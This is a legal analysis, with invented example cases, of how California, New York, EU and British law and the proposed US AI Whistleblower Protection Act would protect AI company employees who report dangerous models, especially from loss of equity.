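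The directive does not cover a danger that breaches no EU law. The AI Act narrows this gap by requiring providers of the most powerful models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", including serious risks to public health and safety. The Act presumes that a model needs these precautions if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. An employee who thinks a released model is dangerously unprotected may therefore have reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, even if nobody has yet found one.

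Her position is weaker if the company hasn't released the model, because the AI Act exempts much research and testing before a model reaches the market. National law can cover some of these cases. Ireland, where several American AI companies have European offices, protects reports that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if the danger breaks no law.

In a more straightforward example of a breach, Kim's complaint alleges that in August 2025 his supervisor misrepresented features of a model to avoid testing that EU law required, until Elon Musk intervened. The directive would now protect an employee in Europe who reported something similar to the authorities.

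Article 15 protects public disclosure, including to a newspaper, in three situations:

- The employee reported to the authorities, with or without reporting internally first, and they took no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases.
- She reasonably believes the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
- She reasonably believes that going to the authorities would expose her to retaliation or has little chance of working, for example because someone may destroy evidence.

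Because the waiting period can outlast a 90-day exercise window, someone who reports to the AI Office on her last day may lose her options before she can cite the office's lack of response as grounds for going to the press. The directive still protects her from retaliation for the report itself while she waits.

Its ban on retaliation is also broad. Article 19 lists fifteen forms, including dismissal, poor references, blacklisting, discrimination and financial loss. The list doesn't mention shares, but the general definition covers any "direct or indirect act or omission" in a work-related context that causes unjustified harm. Refusing an extension that other leavers receive could easily qualify. Once the employee shows that she made a protected report and suffered harm, the company must prove it had a good reason.

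Under Article 24, no contract, including an agreement to use private arbitration, can waive or limit these rights. An employee isn't liable for breaking a confidentiality clause if she reasonably believed she had to disclose the information to reveal the breach.

These rights are hard to use against a company with no European employer or assets. A researcher in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but a European court may be unable to protect her job or shares. The AI Act protection is only four months old, and no court appears to have ruled on it.

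### Britain's tests for going to a newspaper

Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 protects disclosures about crimes, breaches of legal duties and danger to anyone's health or safety. A worker who reports a danger must reasonably believe that she is acting in the public interest and that her information tends to show the danger. She doesn't have to identify a law the company broke or show that more than 50 people are at risk.

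In Britain, the Court of Appeal held in *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018) that a whistleblower's disclosure needs enough specific facts to show the kind of wrongdoing or danger alleged. A description of a failed safety test would probably qualify, but a broad warning like Jacob Coxon's, that competition is pushing the whole industry to cut corners, might not.

The danger must also be "likely", which is a difficult test for people worried about improbable disasters. In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), an appeal tribunal said that "likely" means more probable than not, though that case concerned a breach of a legal duty. A researcher who thinks a model has a 10% chance of causing mass deaths could argue that the model already endangers people, just as a driver who runs red lights endangers pedestrians before he hits anyone. No British court seems to have considered this argument for AI.

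The act makes it easiest to report to an employer, and next easiest to an official on a government list of approved recipients. The government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, does not appear to be on it. A disclosure to a newspaper has to pass harder tests:

1. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true.
2. She must not disclose it for personal gain, so selling the story could lose her the protection.
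3. She must have already told her employer or an approved official, or reasonably fear retaliation if she does. A reasonable fear that the employer will hide evidence is also enough if there is no approved official for the problem.
4. Going to the newspaper must be reasonable in all the circumstances, including how serious the danger is and what the employer did about earlier warnings.

For an "exceptionally serious" danger, she can skip the third test. A credible warning about biological weapons is a good candidate.

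Section 43J voids any agreement between a worker and her employer to the extent that it prevents a protected disclosure. This could void part of DeepMind's lifelong silence clause, but only for disclosures that meet the legal tests for protection.

Former workers have protection too. In *Woodward v Abbey National* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that a former employee could sue over retaliation that happened after she left. In *Onyango v Berkeley* (2013), an appeal tribunal extended the protection to disclosures made after the job ended. The act covers any "deliberate failure to act", which could include refusing to extend an exercise window. Compensation has no upper limit.

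A researcher in London often works for a British subsidiary, while its American parent grants the options and runs the share sales. The act mainly covers retaliation by the employer, its staff and its agents, so she may have to prove that the parent acted as the subsidiary's agent, or that the subsidiary influenced the parent's decision.

### What each law would do for Omar

| | California | New York | EU | Britain |
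|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover him after he leaves? | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it cover a legal danger? | Yes, if it is catastrophic | Yes | Only if he reasonably suspects a breach, unless national law goes further | Yes, if someone's safety is likely to be endangered |
| Does it protect the newspaper interview? | No | No | Under Article 15 | If it passes the extra tests |
| Can losing the extension or share sale count as retaliation? | Unclear for a former employee | Unclear | Probably | Probably, if the employer is responsible |
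| Does it override a silencing contract? | For protected reports only | Not expressly | For protected reports and disclosures | For protected disclosures |

Omar's best case is in Britain. He had told his manager, so he satisfies the third test for a newspaper disclosure, and the danger may be serious enough that he does not need to. He would still have to persuade a tribunal that the danger was likely and that going to a newspaper was reasonable.

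In the EU, his legal protection would depend much on what he told the newspaper. If he said only that the model was dangerous, the company could argue that he hadn't alleged a breach of any covered law. He would be safer if he explained which risks the company had failed to assess or mitigate. Since he hadn't gone to the authorities first, he would also need reasonable grounds to believe that the danger was imminent or obvious, that reporting it to them would have exposed him to retaliation, or that they were unlikely to deal with it effectively.

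California and New York don't protect the interview, so Omar would have to sue over his earlier warning to his manager. In its defence, the company could admit that it denied him the extension because of the interview and say that the internal warning had nothing to do with it. Omar could reply that punishing a public warning isn't a "legitimate" reason under SB 53, but a California court might reject that argument because the legislature chose not to protect disclosures to newspapers.

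His position would be stronger if he had told California's attorney general about the danger while he still worked at the company. The company couldn't lawfully punish him for that report, although it could still try to claim that it was punishing him for the interview. In New York he could also report after leaving, because section 740 covers former employees. Neither report would warn the public unless officials acted on it or published it.

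In all four places, the extensions that the company gave the two other leavers are some of Omar's best evidence. They suggest that it could have given him one too and chose not to. The company might have an innocent explanation, such as a promise it made to the others before they resigned. But without those extensions, Omar would find it much harder to show that his warning affected the company's decision.

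If the company never gives anyone an extension, he probably has no retaliation claim over his lapsed options, because none of these laws requires a company to give more than 90 days to exercise them. He could still challenge his exclusion from the tender offer if other former employees could sell.

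## The AI Whistleblower Protection Act and the loss of equity

No U.S. federal law gives private-sector AI staff general protection for reporting a danger that involves no violation of law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would provide that protection. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 as S. 1792, and the House version is H.R. 3460, but Congress has not passed either. Unlike California's SB 53, the bill clearly covers former employees, but it does not mention equity.

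### What a researcher could report

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* protects employees and independent contractors in any role, including people who have left. They could report three things:

1. A security lapse that could let someone steal AI technology at or near the state of the art.
2. A violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI.
3. A failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

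The whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief that one of these has happened. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths, so its threshold is far lower than SB 53's. Federal employees have been protected for decades when they report a "substantial and specific danger", so courts have had time to work out what the phrase means. A failed biological weapons test on a particular model would fit that description much better than Jacob Coxon's warning about competition across the industry.

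The Act's wording about an appropriate response is new to federal whistleblower law, and Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to delete it. They wrote their analysis, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, for two nonprofits, the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment. They argue that a whistleblower would have to show both the danger and the company's inadequate response, and that a company could point to any cosmetic step as an appropriate response.

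The reasonable-belief standard reduces this problem, since she wouldn't have to prove that the response was inadequate. But the wording could leave the earliest warnings unprotected. When Omar, the invented safety tester, first told his manager that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company had not yet had a chance to respond. It could argue that he had reported a danger but not a failure to deal with it.

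The bill also doesn't cover violations of state law. If Nora's company skipped a test that its published safety framework promised, it broke California's rules but perhaps no federal one. To be protected by the bill, she would have to show that skipping the test was a failure to respond to a specific danger. Gitau and colleagues would add violations of state AI laws. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, would go further and cover breaches of a company's own safety procedures, whether or not any law requires them.

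### Congress, regulators and the press

The bill protects reports to the US attorney general, regulators, law enforcement agencies and any member or committee of Congress. It also protects reports to a supervisor or someone else at the company with authority to deal with the problem.

The bill does not protect statements to the press. If the company refused Omar an extension because he gave an interview, he would have no claim under the bill. As in California and New York, he would have to rely on his earlier warning to his manager.

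Speaking to Congress is a partial way around this. The bill protects testimony in congressional investigations and information given to a committee, even if they are made public. Omar would need a committee willing to invite him, but he could then describe the failed test at a televised hearing and keep his protection. He could still lose it by repeating the same facts to a reporter.

### How a complaint would work

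Someone who suffers retaliation would first file a complaint with the Labor Department. If the department hadn't issued a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The burden of proof would work much as it does under SB 53, so she would only have to show that her report contributed to the company's action.

Under the bill, a whistleblower must file a complaint with the Labor Department before suing. The bill borrows the procedures for that complaint from an aviation whistleblower law, which allows only 90 days to file. *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the law firm that represented OpenAI whistleblowers, gives the time limit as at least three years. That figure may falsely reassure readers, because the bill's limits of three and six years apply to lawsuits. Unless Congress sets a different period for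 complaints, a researcher who waits a year could lose her claim before she reaches court.

A whistleblower who wins gets their job back, double back pay with interest, compensatory damages including legal fees, and "any other appropriate remedy". The bill does not provide punitive damages or a reward for reporting.

No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first. This would have mattered at OpenAI, whose 2024 exit release required disputes to go to arbitration. But the ban on waivers covers only the rights in the bill, so a company could still enforce an otherwise valid promise not to criticise it in a newspaper.

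### Four ways to lose equity

The bill bans discrimination in the terms of employment "or post-employment". That wording covers action against a former employee's equity more clearly than the laws in California and New York do, because nearly all such action happens after she leaves. She would still have to link the loss to a protected report.

Cancelled vested equity is the loss that fits most easily within the ban. If a company cancelled Nora's shares because she had written to a senator, that would almost certainly be discrimination in a post-employment term. A court could award her the value of the shares or order the company to return them.

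A refusal to extend the exercise window is a harder case, because the company would say that an extension is a favour it owes no one. But it can still discriminate in choosing who gets one. If it gave two other departing employees more time and refused Omar, the bill's wording seems broad enough to cover him. The most useful remedy would be an order reopening his exercise window, so the court wouldn't have to value his options.

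Exclusion from a tender offer probably counts as discrimination too, but the loss may be hard to measure because the former employee still owns the shares. Suppose Omar had planned to sell 5,000 shares at $110. If they are worth $55 at trial, he has lost $275,000. If they are worth $150, the company can argue that excluding him made him $200,000 richer. He might reply that he needed the money two years ago and had to bear a risk he had wanted to avoid. An order admitting him to the next tender offer would help if the company held one.

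Options can also lapse while an employee disputes her dismissal. A 90-day exercise window would close about three months before she could first take the case to court, and the options would lapse even sooner if the company alleged cause. The aviation procedure lets the Labor Department order an employee's reinstatement after a preliminary finding in her favour, but the department often runs well past its 60-day deadline, and reinstatement wouldn't automatically revive the options.

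The company might also argue that she could have limited her loss by exercising in time. That is a fair point against someone who needed $5,000 to exercise, but a poor one against Omar, who needed $771,000.

Suppose the company had fired Omar for a protected report, his options lapsed, and he spent a year out of work. His salary was $300,000 and his options had a paper gain of $2 million. His award before interest and legal fees could vary enormously:

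| How the court treats the options | Award |
|---|---:|
| Too speculative to compensate | $600,000 |
| Ordinary damages, on top of double salary | $2.6 million |
| Part of back pay, so the gain is doubled too | $4.6 million |

The bill doesn't settle which row applies. Gitau and colleagues think that it probably lets people recover vested equity, and that back pay or other damages probably include unvested equity. But they describe the case law as thin and contested, citing *Shah v. Skillz*, in which a California court held that stock options are not wages. That decision concerned state law, so a federal judge interpreting "back pay" could disagree with it.

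People who resigned before the retaliation usually have no lost salary to double, so if equity doesn't count as back pay, the bill's main deterrent doesn't protect them.

### Pricing shares that nobody can freely sell

When a company cancels someone's shares, a court can look up the price if the company is listed, but a private company's shares may have several prices at once. The board's valuation for tax purposes is often lower than the price investors paid in the last funding round, partly because investors usually buy a class of stock with extra rights. A tender offer may set another price.

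The date matters even more. Suppose a private company cancels Nora's 30,000 shares and the case takes two years:

| Price the court uses | Damages |
|---|---:|
| Board's valuation on the day of cancellation, $40 | $1.2 million |
| Investors' price in the last funding round, $55 | $1.65 million |
| Market price after an IPO two years later, $100 | $3 million |

If the company fails before the trial, it will argue that Nora lost nothing, and if it succeeds, it will argue that she would have sold early. Both sides would hire experts, and Nora might have to pay hers long before she could recover the cost.

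For unvested equity, the court must also estimate how long the employee would have stayed. A researcher who had told friends that she planned to resign in the spring would struggle to claim stock due to vest in the autumn.

This uncertainty makes the bill a weaker deterrent. Nora has to decide whether to report before she knows whether a court would award her $3 million or nothing, while the company can spread the same risk over many employees. Returning the shares would avoid most of the valuation problem, and Congress could easily name that remedy in the bill. Anthropic's listing has made its employees' losses easier to value.

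### Proposed changes to the bill

In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues, three of the four people behind the July analysis, asked for a sentence in the bill that expressly makes equity clawbacks a form of retaliation. The July analysis would instead change the remedy, so that double back pay included "equity or equity-like compensation" owed to the whistleblower. The bill would benefit from both changes, since the first affects whether the company broke the law and the second affects how much it must pay.

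Even together, the two changes would mainly help people whose equity the company cancelled or bought back. Refusing to extend an exercise window isn't naturally a clawback, and a company doesn't "owe" anyone a place in a discretionary tender offer. To cover all four losses, the bill would also need to ban less favourable treatment in exercise deadlines and share sales. Pausing the exercise window while a retaliation complaint is pending would help too.

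Gitau and colleagues argue that a remedy limited to salary might cover only 20% to 30% of the real harm. Their pay figures suggest a smaller gap for a typical year. They report median pay of about $557,000 for Anthropic engineers, with 44% to 57% in equity, so doubling the cash part would roughly replace a full year's pay. The shortfall is much worse for people who lose stock from earlier years that has since multiplied in value, a group that includes many of the senior people with the most to report.

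The second proposal, modeled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17, would make it illegal to impose a silencing agreement. The current bill helps a whistleblower after she has spoken and the company tries to enforce the contract, so it does little for someone who believes the contract and keeps quiet.

Daniel Kokotajlo's case helped inspire the bill, but the bill as written might not have protected him, because OpenAI made the same threat to everyone who left and wasn't punishing him for a report to an official. A ban on silencing agreements might not have protected him either. It would cover only agreements that people could reasonably read as restricting protected reports, and OpenAI's release allowed reports to government agencies.

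Another of the July proposals would protect public disclosure if official channels had failed or were likely to fail or lead to retaliation, or if the danger was imminent and serious. A lifelong ban on criticism would then restrict some protected speech, and imposing it would be illegal. The two changes would therefore achieve much more together than separately.

The third main proposal concerns outside testers. AI companies rely on independent evaluators and academics, often unpaid, to look for dangerous behaviour in their models. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, so it would not protect an unpaid tester who reported a problem from retaliation by the AI company. These testers seldom hold the company's stock, but the company can cut off their access to its models, which they need to do their work.

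Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. This is a sensible limit, though it would leave out researchers who test public models on their own initiative, whom Sayidali and colleagues also worry about. There is good reason to define these relationships carefully, since the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary instead of the listed company. An AI company that keeps staff equity in a separate entity, as OpenAI did with Aestas, might try a similar argument.

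The July analysis also proposes fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue, protection for workers whose visas depend on their employer, and court orders to preserve a whistleblower's position while her case continues. These orders could matter most for equity, because options can lapse before a case ends, and an order to preserve them would do little after that.

### The case against wider protection

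Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025), a guide from a law firm that represents employers, warns of complaints about biased algorithms, weak safeguards and "other subjective concerns". Under its interpretation, the bill would cover nearly any AI system, so a retailer that uses AI to screen job applicants could face the same claims as a company training frontier models. Employers would have to preserve messages and internal reports and revise their confidentiality agreements. Congress could address many of these concerns by limiting the danger provision to developers of advanced models, though other companies can also use AI dangerously.

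The risk to trade secrets and security is a more serious objection. A safety report may contain the instructions that make a model dangerous, or describe a weakness that a foreign government could use to steal the model. The bill allows reports to any member of Congress and sets no rules for how offices must store them. A secure reporting channel would address most of this objection without narrowing anyone's rights.

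Companies could also invoke the bill's requirement that a disclosure be a "lawful act" against whistleblowers. The existing federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets to officials doesn't cover reports of a danger that breaks no law, so a company might argue that such a report was unlawful because it revealed a trade secret. The whistleblower would answer that Congress can't have invited reports of dangers that break no law and withheld protection from nearly everyone who makes one. That argument should succeed, but a sentence in the bill settling the point would make it unnecessary.

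The security objection is strongest when applied to protecting public disclosure. The July proposal excludes classified information, but much hazardous material at AI companies isn't classified. A better version would also exclude model weights and usable weapons instructions, since a person can tell the public that a safety test failed without revealing either.

Some reports will be mistaken or opportunistic. An employee who expects to be fired could report a safety concern to her manager and later call the dismissal retaliation. The bill's low standard for connecting the two would help her, and the July proposal to presume retaliation for any penalty within 90 days would help her more. If her complaint is frivolous or made in bad faith, the borrowed aviation procedure lets the Labor Department charge her no more than $1,000 towards the company's legal fees.

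Doubling lost equity could encourage weak claims. Anthropic's unvested stock units average about $16 million per employee, so even a weak claim could bring a large settlement. The company could still defeat the claim with good evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway, and a safety complaint must rest on a reasonable belief. Congress could also reduce the incentive for weak claims by requiring companies to return lost equity in full and double only salary. That would fully compensate most whistleblowers without giving them windfalls, although it would deter rich companies less.

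Employers that pay severance also have a legitimate interest in knowing that the dispute is over, and a departing employee may prefer guaranteed money to years in court. Read literally, the bill's ban on waivers could prevent even a well-advised employee from giving up a claim she already has. The aviation procedure does allow settlements that the Labor Department joins, so the problem mostly concerns private deals made before anyone files a complaint. Congress could permit those deals if the employee had a lawyer and kept her right to report, since a company can settle a dispute over her dismissal without requiring her silence about a public danger.

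### Where the bills stand in December 2026

The bill has had bipartisan support from the start. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Sen. Chris Coons, 2025) lists three Republican and three Democratic Senate sponsors. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored the House version. In June 2025, 22 groups urged the chairman of the Senate's health and labor committee to support the bill, according to the Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley.

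The Senate bill is still in that committee, and neither chamber appears to have voted on its version. In *The Future of AI Regulation*, an article for the National Whistleblower Center, Smulison describes both bills as pending. They will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons tried to get nearly identical protections passed faster by proposing them as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress almost always passes, as Sayidali and colleagues reported. But amendments are easy to propose. The Congressional Record (2026) shows that senators filed dozens to the same bill on June 23 alone, and the Senate set them all aside for possible later consideration. By early December there was no public sign that either chamber had adopted the whistleblower amendment.

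The Great American AI Act is at an earlier stage. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026, and do not appear to have formally introduced it since. Samp, Tobey and colleagues write in *US Federal* that the draft includes whistleblower protections. ArentFox Schiff reported in *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* that many observers thought it unlikely to get through committee or the House.

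If the draft did pass, safety staff might lose some whistleblower protection. For three years, it would block state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, including the frontier safety laws in California and New York, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). It would preserve general laws, so California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 would probably survive. But an employee can't report a breach of a state safety rule that no longer applies, and SB 53's whistleblower section might be blocked along with the rest of that law.

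A newer bill would cover much more of the economy, including most AI companies. Trahan, Jan Schakowsky and Tom Kean introduced it in October 2026 to protect people who report wrongdoing at current or former workplaces under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction (Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026). It could help an employee who knows that her company deceived customers about a model's safety, but she would probably still need to allege wrongdoing, not just danger.
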